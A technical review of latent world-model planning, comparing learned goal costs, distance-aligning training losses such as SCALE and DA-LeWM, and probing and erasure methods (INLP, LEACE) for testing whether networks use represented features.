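| Task | Plain distance | Same nodes, straight lines | Shortest path | Shortest path, exact predictions |
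|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Reacher | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100% | not tested |
| Cube | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% | 74% |
| PushT | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% | 36% |

The version in the straight-line column has the same penalty for predictions unlike anything in the training data but gains little, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why the graph helps. The last column shows that prediction errors account for all the remaining failures in TwoRoom but not on PushT, where a better cost and perfect predictions together still leave nearly two-thirds of the far goals unreached.

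You et al. expect contact to be difficult for any cost of this kind. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but it can't lift the cube. If the encoder places the two states next to each other, the graph will link them.

In TwoRoom, the graph can also have links that cross the wall, because links get longer with fewer nodes or more neighbours per node. Every graph with such a link scored 22 to 51 points lower than the default on goals 75 steps ahead. Using fewer nodes changes other things as well, so one graph for a separately trained model gives better evidence that these links are the cause. Two of its links happened to cross the wall, and the planner reached 16% of the 33 goals whose shortest path used one of them, compared with 96% of the other 67.

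### Keeping the predictable directions

Jang and Ryoo's projection also needs no state labels. It measures distance only along the most predictable latent directions. They tested it in a harder setting, with goals 50 steps ahead and rollouts twice the usual length. The projection raised success from 60.0% to 96.7% in TwoRoom, from 42.0% to 96.7% in a U-shaped point maze, and by 15.3 percentage points in a larger maze.

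Choosing directions by variance instead, with principal component analysis, lowered success rates by an average of 13.1 points across six tasks. This is unsurprising, because SIGReg makes the variances nearly equal, so they barely distinguish one direction from another. Removing the constraint that keeps the same directions over any number of steps also lowered TwoRoom success, to 88.0%.

Jang and Ryoo also trained the directed head from *Progress-JEPA* on the same frozen models. On average, it beat the projection by 0.9 points in the usual setting and 1.7 in the harder one, so time labels helped very little on these tasks. The projection also uses some outside information, because Jang and Ryoo chose the number of directions by measuring planning success on a separate set of goals.

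The projection brought no clear gain on PushT, Reacher or Cube. For Cube, the probe scores suggest a reason. A linear probe on the 32 most predictable directions recovers the cube's horizontal position with $R^2$ of about 0.96, but its $R^2$ is 0.00 for both the cube's height and the gripper's opening. A planner that measures distance only in those directions can't tell whether the arm has lifted the cube. How predictable a direction is gives a clue to what it encodes, but doesn't determine whether the task depends on that direction.

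### Learning from the planner's own attempts

In all these methods, the data exist before planning starts. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, instead collect data by running the planner. Plain distance usually works near the goal, so the planner starts close to each goal, and a small network called an *adapter* learns from its attempts. The starting positions then move outward in bands, and the planner uses the latest adapter to collect the next round of data.

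Their world model uses I-JEPA, a frozen general-purpose vision encoder that turns an image into 256 patch vectors of 1,280 numbers each. The adapter transforms every patch vector before the planner compares the prediction with the goal. It initially leaves the vectors unchanged, so planning starts with the plain distance. Training then lowers the cost of later frames in a successful attempt relative to earlier ones. Training also uses failed attempts. A frame that resembles several successful routes to the same goal should cost less than one that resembles none.

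In DotWall, another two-room task, success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 cases. Most of the gain came from goals in the opposite room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 of 25. For goals in the same room, they rose from 21 to 25 of 25. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 41 to 48 of 50. These goals were not used to fit the adapter.

The method requires a way to detect when an attempt has succeeded and a way to start the agent near a goal. It also requires many attempts (6,121 in DotWall). Mylonas and Spyropoulos warn that the number of starting positions would grow quickly in tasks with more than two coordinates.

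### Missing doorways and moved walls

How well a learned cost works depends on whether its training data cover the places a plan has to pass through. Li and colleagues showed this with heads trained on true route lengths, which ruled out bad labels as the cause of failure. One head was trained only on positions at least 95 pixels from the nearest door, and half of its training pairs had one position on each side of the wall. Using this head, the planner reached none of the 100 goals. When half of the training positions were near a door, with just as many pairs across the wall, the success rate was 100%.

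They ran a similar comparison with time gaps, again on one model, and success rose from 7% to 60% when more pairs had an endpoint near the door. Most of this gain came from goals in the same room as the dot (2% to 94%), while goals across the wall improved only from 12% to 26%. So the extra frames helped with more than the route through the door, probably by also covering a large central part of the arena where the head would otherwise have had to generalize from frames elsewhere.

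A cost learned on one floor plan may not fit another. Li and colleagues moved the door without retraining the head that had learned true route lengths. Planning with that head reached 70% of goals with the door in one new place and 44% in another, far more than with latent distance (7% and 4%). When they rotated the wall to horizontal, the head, latent distance and a combination of the two all reached none. The head may therefore not be the only part that failed, since the frozen predictor probably handled the horizontal wall just as poorly.

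The adapter of Mylonas and Spyropoulos looks better on new layouts, but they tested it less stringently. On four layouts with the wall and door in new places, it ordered 85.8% of position pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for plain distance. They computed these costs from rendered images and didn't run the planner on those layouts, so prediction errors couldn't affect the result.

### Better rankings with little more success

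PushT is the clearest case in which a better cost isn't enough. Li and colleagues gave their heads more help there than in TwoRoom, training them on true differences in the position of the block, its angle and the position of the pusher. They also tried a combined cost, which puts latent distance and the head's output on the same scale within each batch of candidates and adds them:

$$C = \frac{c_{\text{latent}} - \operatorname{mean}(c_{\text{latent}})}{\operatorname{sd}(c_{\text{latent}})} + \lambda\,\frac{m - \operatorname{mean}(m)}{\operatorname{sd}(m)} .$$

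For goals 50 steps ahead, the head alone raised rank agreement on random candidates from 0.49 to 0.96, but success only from 40.0% to 42.0%. The combined cost had lower agreement (0.82) but higher success (52.7%). Latent distance evidently helps the search in a way that rank agreement on random candidates doesn't measure. For goals 25 steps ahead, where latent distance already succeeds 88% of the time, the head alone lowered success to 78%.

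At 75 steps, the combined cost more than halved the average final distance to the goal, from 219.7 to 103.7, but success rose only from 16% to 22%. An attempt succeeds only if the pusher, the block and its angle are all close enough at once, so a plan can end much nearer the goal and still fail. Few of the random candidates met that standard, so even a perfect ranking would often have put a failing plan first.

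Li and colleagues report two conflicting sets of results for Reacher and Cube, so neither task shows a reliable gain. In one set, the larger of two heads trained on time gaps raised success from 88.7% to 94.0% on Reacher and from 6.7% to 11.0% on Cube. In the other, which they describe as a separate diagnostic, a head of the same size lowered success on Reacher to 79.0% and left Cube at 7.3%.

A new cost can also make planning worse in TwoRoom. On seven other LeWM checkpoints, with goals 25 steps ahead, the learned cost raised the success rate on four, left two unchanged and lowered one from 45 to 30 of 50 goals. That drop of 30 percentage points is the only one of the seven differences that is statistically distinguishable from zero. The checkpoint came from the third epoch of training, and the next earliest came from the nineteenth. One possible reason for the drop is that the third-epoch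 predictor was still inaccurate, which would hurt a learned cost in particular.

### Encoded frames and imagined latents

The heads train on latents of real frames, but the planner applies them to predicted latents. Singh measured how much this increases the head's error. On Singh's own model, the average error was 12.5 frames for pairs of real latents and 12.9 frames, or 3% more, when one latent in each pair was predicted. On the LeWM team's released weights, which have a less accurate predictor, the error grew from 10.4 to 18.0 frames, or 74%.

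Singh then trained a new head on both real and imagined latents from the released model. The error now grew by only 11%, from 7.4 to 8.2 frames. Despite this small increase, the new head reached only 34% of the far goals, compared with 14% for latent distance and 70% for decoded position on the same weights.

Singh's explanation is that the predictor drifts to latents that the encoder could not produce, where a nonlinear head extrapolates badly. A linear probe is safer because a prediction error $e$ changes the decoded position by exactly $We$, which is zero for any error orthogonal to the probe subspace. A nonlinear head can still respond to such errors. More than 95% of the head's squared gradient in Li and colleagues' models lies outside that subspace, so prediction errors there can change the cost directly.

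This can't be the full explanation, at least as measured by average error. The retrained head's error on imagined latents was 8.2 frames, lower than the 12.9 of the head that reached 98% on Singh's own model. But the imagined latents in its training data came from recorded actions, while the planner searches thousands of other action sequences and so runs into the optimizer's curse. An average over recorded actions would miss the errors that this search selects for. Training on sequences from the planner's search might remove more of those errors, but Singh didn't test this.

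A learned cost can capture walls and detours that a position probe ignores, so it seems the better choice when the predictor is accurate. When the predictor is poor, decoded position seems safer, provided known positions are available to fit the probe. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trains a reachability head to estimate whether the agent can reach a given target within a given number of steps. The head trains on both real frames and latents from the predictor's own rollouts, and the training on real frames also changes the encoder.

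## Training the model so that plain distance works

A replacement cost can only use the latents that the encoder already produces. Changing the training loss instead can make the encoder place states at useful distances, so that the planner can keep using the squared difference. Hu and colleagues do this with state labels from the simulator. The labels could help by making the latents record the state more accurately or by making distances between them reflect it. To separate these effects, Hu and colleagues trained a second model on the same labels with a loss that only trains the latents to record the state accurately.

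### SCALE and its control

SCALE (State-CAlibrated Latent Embeddings) adds one term to LeWM's loss. Each training step draws 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes. For pair $k$, made up of frames $i$ and $j$, let

$$x_k = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2, \qquad y_k = \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2,$$

where $q$ holds the task's state variables, each scaled to a standard deviation of one. The added term is

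$$\mathcal L_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{x_k - \bar x}{s_x}\cdot\frac{y_k - \bar y}{s_y},$$

which is one minus the correlation between latent distance and state distance. Doubling every latent distance leaves it unchanged, so it affects only which pairs are relatively far apart. SIGReg still controls the overall spread. The new term trains only the encoder, while the predictor continues to learn from prediction error alone.

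The control, Aux, replaces this term with a regression,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert h(z) - q \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is a small network with one hidden layer, used only in training. Like a probe, $h$ can rescale whatever it reads, so this loss can fall without any change in how much a variable contributes to distance. Hu and colleagues set the weight of this term to get accurate probes, not to get the best planning.

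The first table shows the rank correlation between latent distance and state distance over 1.12 million pairs of held-out frames per task. It includes DINO-WM for comparison.

| Task | LeWM | Aux | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

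Aux hardly changes the alignment on any task, while SCALE raises it on all five. The second table compares linear probe scores with planning success for goals 25 steps ahead. The planner is iCEM, a variant of the cross-entropy method that reuses some of the top-scoring candidates and samples smoother action sequences. Success is an average over two training runs and five search budgets, which range from 30 to 9,000 candidates per plan.

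| Task | Probe $R^2$, LeWM | Probe $R^2$, Aux | Probe $R^2$, SCALE | Success, LeWM | Success, Aux | Success, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |
| Reacher | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.811 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| PushT | 0.923 | 0.984 | 0.947 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |

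The difference between decodable and usable information is clearest in TwoRoom. All three models encode position almost perfectly, but training a decoder with the position labels adds only 0.8 points to success, while training the distance with the same labels adds 10.2. The gap remains with the largest search budget, where LeWM reaches 91.1% of goals, Aux 92.3% and SCALE 99.9%.

The comparison is partly confounded because SCALE also makes the latents easier to predict. Relative to the spread of the candidates' endpoints, SCALE's prediction error in TwoRoom is 21% lower than LeWM's, while Aux's is only 2.5% lower. Some of the ten points may come from this better prediction. Planning with the simulator in place of the predictor, as You and colleagues did for LeWM, would show how much. The test also leaves out the far goals on which plain distance does worst.

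### Where decoding was the bottleneck

On PushT, Aux scores 0.8 points higher than SCALE, although its alignment is 0.18 and SCALE's is 0.77. The gap is smaller than the variation between test sets, but Aux also scores higher with the ordinary cross-entropy method (74.3% against 73.1%). If LeWM lacked only alignment on PushT, SCALE should have scored clearly higher than Aux.

The probe scores may explain why it didn't. Aux helps noticeably only on PushT and Cube, the two tasks where LeWM's linear probe scores leave much room for improvement. On Cube, the probe's $R^2$ for one of the two numbers describing the gripper's direction is −0.26 in LeWM and 0.99 in Aux. On the other three tasks, LeWM's probes already score at least 0.995, and Aux changes success by between −2.2 and +1.2 points. So the labels seem to help by supplying missing information, or by reshaping distance when the information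 is already present. Five tasks are too few to establish this pattern, but it fits the results better than the idea that one of the two properties always limits planning.

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, found more cases in which the latents are too imprecise. In a cube-stacking task, an attempt succeeds only if the robot's hand ends within 2 cm of its goal, but a linear probe of LeWM locates the hand with a median error of 3.2 cm. Their added loss resembles Aux. They train a linear head to recover the quantities in the task's success test from both encoded and predicted latents, then discard the head after training. On the same 2,000 trials per task, the added loss raised success from 91.5% to 95.0% on PushT, from 68.5% to 71.9% on Cube, and from 30.1% to about 35% on stacking. Each figure comes from one trained model. Five stacking models with different seeds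 and loss weights gained between 1.35 and 11.35 points.

Planning can also get worse when decoding improves. When Hara and Suzuki applied the loss to a predictor built on a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the error in the hand's predicted position fell from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, but stacking success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Reweighting the distance along the directions the head uses didn't restore success to the baseline, so underweighting of the hand's position can't fully explain the drop.

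### Aligned distances with inaccurate predictions

DINO-WM's alignment on PushT is 0.70, compared with 0.13 for LeWM, but it reaches fewer of the goals (51.7% versus 63.9%). Hu and colleagues also measured prediction error as the squared distance between the predicted final latent and the encoding of the true outcome. They divided this by the average squared distance between two random outcomes to make models with different latents comparable.

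| Task | Error, LeWM | Error, DINO-WM | Success, LeWM | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.36 | 0.15 | 82.5% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 2.42 | 1.95 | 80.9% | 90.4% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.59 | 78.8% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.320 | 0.323 | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| PushT | 0.035 | 0.282 | 63.9% | 51.7% |

The model with the lower prediction error succeeds more often on every task, though Cube is close to a tie on both measures, while the model with the higher alignment does so only on TwoRoom. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that prediction error decides the outcome, but it shows that distances measured on real frames are a poor guide when the planner must use inaccurate predictions.

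Hu and colleagues prove a bound that contains both sources of error. Suppose the planner picks the lowest-cost candidate out of $M$, and let $\Delta$ be its squared state distance from the goal minus that of the best candidate. Then

$$\Delta \;\le\; 2 s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)} \;+\; \frac{2 s_q}{s_z}\left(2 C\epsilon + \epsilon^2\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation, over these candidates, between squared latent and state distance to the goal when the outcomes are encoded without prediction error. The standard deviations of the two distances are $s_z$ and $s_q$, $\epsilon$ is the largest prediction error, and $C$ is the largest latent distance from an outcome to the goal. With 300 candidates, perfect predictions and a correlation of 0.99, the bound still allows a loss of about 3.5 standard deviations. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one standard deviation requires a correlation above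 0.999. The bound shows how the errors combine, but it is far too loose to explain SCALE's gains.

A predictor can also track the agent's position accurately but mispredict what a different action would change. *Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng et al., 2026) tested this by comparing rollouts that differ only in their first block of actions. On TwoRoom, a linear readout of LeWM's encoded frames recovered position with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A readout of the predicted difference between two such rollouts had an $R^2$ of −0.10, which is worse than always guessing the average difference.

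One remedy is to restore the simulator to a recorded state, execute two different actions from it, and train the model so that the difference between its two predictions matches the measured difference. On Cube, a thousand such pairs, about 0.5% of the usual data, raised success from 66% to 76%. On TwoRoom, combining the pairs with a second loss, which requires the previous latent to be recoverable from the next latent and the action, raised the $R^2$ for the difference to 0.69. The pairs alone raised TwoRoom success only from 86% to 88%, while the second loss alone raised it to 100%, so the poor prediction of action differences was not the main obstacle in TwoRoom.

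### Predicting actions instead of states

DA-LeWM, the version of LeWM by Wang and colleagues that predicts actions, needs no state labels. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{LeWM}} + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{inv}}(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{goal}}(z_t, z_g) - a_t\rVert^2,$$

with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. The first head has to recover the block of five actions that led from one latent to the next. The second has to predict the next block from the current latent and the latent of a frame 5, 10 or 15 steps later in the same recording. Wang and colleagues discard both heads before planning, so the cost is still the plain distance.

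An encoder can meet the first requirement by making larger actions produce larger movements in the latent space. The loss doesn't force this, since the direction of the movement alone could identify the action. On PushT, the rank correlation between action size and movement size was −0.03 for LeWM, 0.38 with the first head and 0.43 with both.

The results below compare the versions after one epoch of training on PushT. Rank agreement measures how similarly the planning cost and the true cost rank random plans. The version with all heads also predicts rough proxies for reward and value.

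| Version | State probe $R^2$ | Action probe $R^2$ | Goal-action probe $R^2$ | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| First head only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| All heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

Models with nearly equal probe scores differ by up to 43 points in success rate. Most of that difference comes from the goal head, which doesn't improve rank agreement. Success also depends heavily on the goal head's weight, $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.03$, PushT success is 63.3%, about the same as without the head. With $\beta = 0.3$, it is 89.3%, but Reacher success drops to 78.0%, below LeWM's 82.0%. Each result comes from a single training run.

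After ten epochs, DA-LeWM leads the published LeWM on PushT by only 2.7 points, or four of the 150 test episodes, and the two models' scores come from different evaluations. Most of the one-epoch gap therefore seems to reflect how quickly the models learn. LeWM's own loss also produces a usable distance for nearby PushT goals, but it takes longer.

After one epoch, models with nearly equal probe scores planned very differently, and the later shrinkage doesn't change that. The shrinkage does show that the 43-point difference doesn't reflect a permanent limit of LeWM's training objective. It also suggests that a probe is a poor guide to when training is finished, since LeWM's state score was already 0.90 when the planner was missing half its goals.

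The larger gaps on other tasks also need careful interpretation. DA-LeWM scored 96.0% on TwoRoom, nine points above LeWM's published 87%, but LeWM reached 98.0% in Wang and colleagues' own one-epoch comparison. On Cube, DA-LeWM leads the published figure by 6.7 points. Wang and colleagues also report that DA-LeWM stayed ahead in matched ten-epoch runs on all four tasks. All these tests use goals about 25 steps ahead, so DA-LeWM may have a lasting advantage on distant goals, but this has not been tested.

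### Straighter paths and time labels

Recorded episodes contain another free source of supervision, the order of their frames. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, use it to reduce the bending of latent paths. They take the movements $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ and $v_{t+1}$ between three consecutive latents and penalise the angle between them,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

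Suppose a latent moves one unit per step and turns by 30 degrees each time, always in the same plane and direction. After six steps it is 3.9 units from its start, and after twelve it is back where it began, so the distance to a goal twelve steps away would be zero, as if the agent had already reached it. If the latent turns by only 5 degrees per step, the distances after six and twelve steps are 5.9 and 11.5, close to the step counts.

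The penalty applies only along recorded paths, so it doesn't directly constrain the distance between states from different episodes. It also doesn't depend on the length of each step. Wang, Bounou and colleagues report that success with a gradient-based planner improved by 20–60% without replanning and 20–30% with it. They also prove that straighter latents speed up gradient descent when the latent dynamics are linear, but this doesn't help the cross-entropy method.

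*The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests straightening on models that avoid collapse by blocking the gradient through the prediction target, with six training seeds per task. Straightening raised success from 44.0% to 62.1% on PushT and from 65.0% to 88.0% on hard goals in a U-shaped maze. It made almost no difference on hard goals in a larger maze or on Reacher. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) adds the same penalty to LeWM and finds the clearest gains on Cube and TwoRoom.

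Time order can also supply explicit targets. *Predictive but Not Plannable* trains a reachability head, in a method called RC-aux, and *Progress-JEPA* trains a directed cost to match the number of steps between two frames. Both methods change the encoder during training, so they can improve plain distance too. *Progress-JEPA* compares them with LeWM on the same episodes, and the table gives each model's success when planning with plain distance.

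| Task | LeWM | RC-aux | Progress-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 97.4% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Reacher | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| PushT | 83.6% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| Cube | 68.0% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

The only large gain is on Cube, and it may not come from the time labels alone, because both methods also train the predictor over several steps at once. On PushT, the time labels alone raised average success over three training runs from 70.4% to 74.3%, and adding multi-step prediction raised it to 79.8%. Multi-step prediction alone averaged 57.0% with a standard deviation of 43.5 points, so at least one of its three runs must have mostly failed.

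On the same PushT model, planning with the learned time cost reaches 69.0% of goals, compared with 86.0% for plain distance, even though the learned cost ranks time gaps better. Most of the extra failures happen after the pusher has touched the block. Time labels can therefore be more useful for shaping the latents than for scoring plans.

### Labels, choice of task and lost content

The idea of training distances to reflect the consequences of actions is much older than these models. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup defined *bisimulation metrics* for decision problems in 2004. In a deterministic environment, such a metric $d$ satisfies

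$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[\, |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, d\big(\mathcal T(s,a), \mathcal T(s',a)\big) \Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\mathcal T$ gives the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one. Two states are close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Zhang and colleagues later trained encoders to match such distances, in a method called DBC. The metric ignores anything that never affects the reward, such as a changing background. But a change of reward changes the metric, and content that was irrelevant before may become essential.

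SCALE replaces the reward with a list of state variables, which someone has to choose and measure. This takes almost no effort in a simulator, but Hara and Suzuki point out that a real robot would need motion capture or an estimator to get the positions of objects. A robot can measure some of its own state more easily, and *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) reports that aligning latents with measured physical states improves planning on four tasks, compared with action recovery alone. SCALE's new loss adds about 13% to the time per training step and nothing to planning time.

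The choice of variables seems to matter little on Hu and colleagues' tasks. Success on Cube depends only on the cube's position, which makes up three of the nine numbers they use and therefore accounts for a third of the average squared distance that the latents should match. Replacing the nine numbers with the simulator's full state of 22 changed success by less than a point.

How strongly training enforces the distance matters more. In single training runs on TwoRoom, success rose steadily from 82.9% without the correlation term to 95.5% at a weight of 1. On PointMaze, it rose from 80.2% without the term to 91.7% at a weight of 0.03, then fell to 75.2% at a weight of 1. SCALE's target in both tasks is straight-line distance, which ignores walls, so strong enforcement may reduce success in a maze that requires detours. The chosen labels also leave out the ball's velocity, which could be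 another reason for the drop.

Partial labels can damage information that a task still needs. When Hara and Suzuki supervised only the hand in the stacking task, trials that required moving just the hand improved by 5.9 points, but trials that also required moving a cube got 8.2 points worse. The probe's error for the base cube, which the hand never touches, rose from 0.96 cm to 3.49 cm. Supervising both the hand and the cubes removed the damage. That remedy works only if the designer knows which objects matter, and a model meant for many tasks will sometimes be used for one that its designers didn't foresee.

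Methods without state labels can also lose content. Wu and colleagues' second loss, which helped so much on TwoRoom, lowered PushT success from 92% to 82% when they used it without the paired actions, and the $R^2$ for the block's orientation fell from 0.81 to 0.49.

Ren and colleagues trace a similar loss to the pressure for predictable latents. They replace SIGReg with a looser rule that requires only a minimum variance in every direction. The resulting distances track progress well in mazes and on Reacher, where success reaches 98.7%, compared with 95.8% for a model with SIGReg. On Cube, success is about 76%, compared with 87.4% with SIGReg. The cube rests most of the time and moves only through contact, so the arm's action explains little of its variation. A variable that is hard to predict raises the training loss, and when the latent has too few dimensions for everything, training can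 drop the cube and keep the arm. The model loses the cube's height early in training. Jang and Ryoo's projection also dropped the cube's height, because it too selected for predictability.

Ren and colleagues address this by reserving a few latent coordinates for things that change slowly. They also change the predictor so that it copies the current latent by default and learns only the change, which makes a resting object very easy to predict. They report that this keeps the manipulated object in the latents and improves planning without state labels, but the method still assumes that the information future tasks need changes slowly.

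## When the decision is made by a learned network

Most planners described so far rank candidates with a fixed formula, so we can calculate how much each latent direction contributes to the choice. Many agents have no such formula and instead use weights learned in training, which can amplify a faint signal. A policy network uses these weights to turn its internal state into an action, and a language model uses them to produce its next word.

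Suppose a network's score for some answer is a weighted sum $s = \sum_j w_j c_j$ of the coordinates along the principal directions. Direction $j$, with variance $\lambda_j$, then contributes $w_j^2\lambda_j$ to the variance of the score, but $2\lambda_j$ to the average squared distance. A direction with a hundredth of another's variance can matter just as much to the score if its weight is ten times as large. A direction's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects a learned decision.

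### Little variance, full function

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

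When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of that layer, the network's accuracy on the easy feature remained perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components.

The researchers also pushed the representation along the difference between its average values with and without a feature. This could flip the reported value of either feature for every string without changing the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push because its two averages are closer together. For a feature with two equally common values, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between the averages. The hard feature has a tenth of the easy one's variance, so its gap is about a third as wide, and a push about a third as long should cross it. Plain distance between the same representations would give the hard feature a tenth of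 the easy one's influence.

The imbalance comes partly from learning order. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. In one exception to the pattern, image networks with residual connections learned colour first but represented shape more strongly when each image contained one object.

Variance can still matter when another network is trained on the representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A network can therefore make full use of a weakly represented feature that a second network, trained on its representations, neglects.

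Probe scores don't measure influence. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe on a speech model identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. The two scores have no common scale, so they don't show that the speaker shapes the representation more than speech sounds do. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the representation and measure the effect on the output.

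### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the rest of a sentence. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vector for each word.
2. Project the vectors so that this classifier has nothing left to read.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none beats guessing the most common label.
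4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure the loss of accuracy.

The first three steps make up *Iterative Nullspace Projection* (INLP). As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. As a second control, they restored the erased property as an explicit label and retrained the final layer to check whether accuracy recovered.

Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the words were visible in the input.

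| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
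| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes recovered phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but erasing them did not lower the network's accuracy. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasure lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. So whether a network uses a property can depend on its task.

The top rows are harder to interpret because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them damages almost any prediction made from them. INLP removes so many because, as with position in LeWM, the property is also present in directions other than the probe's. Suppose two coordinates both record a quantity of unit variance, one with noise of variance 0.01 and the other with noise of variance 1. A linear probe weights them about 100 to 1. Removing its direction leaves the second coordinate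 almost intact, and a new probe still reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.5. A second round of INLP then removes what is left of both coordinates.

*LEACE* (2023) solves this problem for linear readers. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same for every label, or equivalently when no coordinate covaries with the label. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, its formula changes the vectors least:

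$$r(x) = x - B^{+}\,\Pi\,B\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean vector, $B$ rescales the data to equal variance in every direction, $\Pi$ projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the label, and $B^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the two-coordinate example, both coordinates covary equally with the quantity, so the edit keeps only the difference between them, which is pure noise. For coarse part of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP. The largest effect also appeared at layer 11 instead of layer 6, so the choice of eraser can change where a property appears to matter.

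*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original tests. With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure in two of the three. For fine part of speech, word accuracy with INLP was 14.6% after erasure and 4.9% after random removal; with LEACE, it was 71.0% and 94.0%. BERT does seem to use part of speech, but its accuracy depends on it much less than the original experiment indicated.

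If a learned network's output doesn't change after LEACE erases a variable, that is weaker evidence that the network ignores the variable. LEACE removes only what a linear probe can recover, and the network's later layers are nonlinear. In TwoRoom, the dot's position determines the whole latent, so nonlinear functions of position could remain after erasure and still guide a learned policy.

### Pushing along a probe's direction

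A researcher can also try to change a property's value instead of deleting it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studies a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The intervention adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the network's internal state, $x' = x + \alpha p$, to switch a square from one player to the other. It succeeds if the network's next prediction fits the altered board.

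*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied a similar shift to a model of an Atari game. The study covers the world models IRIS, a transformer that predicts discrete image tokens, and DIAMOND, which generates frames by diffusion. In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS recovered the paddle's position with an $R^2$ of 0.999, and the ball's horizontal and vertical positions with 0.85 and 0.58. DIAMOND's scores were similar.

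Zhang then shifted the states in one layer of IRIS along each probe's direction and measured how much the predicted distribution over next tokens changed. The change grew with the size of the shift, with correlations of at least 0.96. At the largest shift reported, moving along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as moving along the ball's. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

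The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A larger shift in almost any direction that later layers respond to should change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also doesn't account for what changed in the output, so a shift meant to move the ball to the left would count as a success even if it blurred the whole image. The experiment shows that IRIS is sensitive to these directions, but not that it uses them to represent the positions of the paddle and ball. Zhang reports no such test for DIAMOND.

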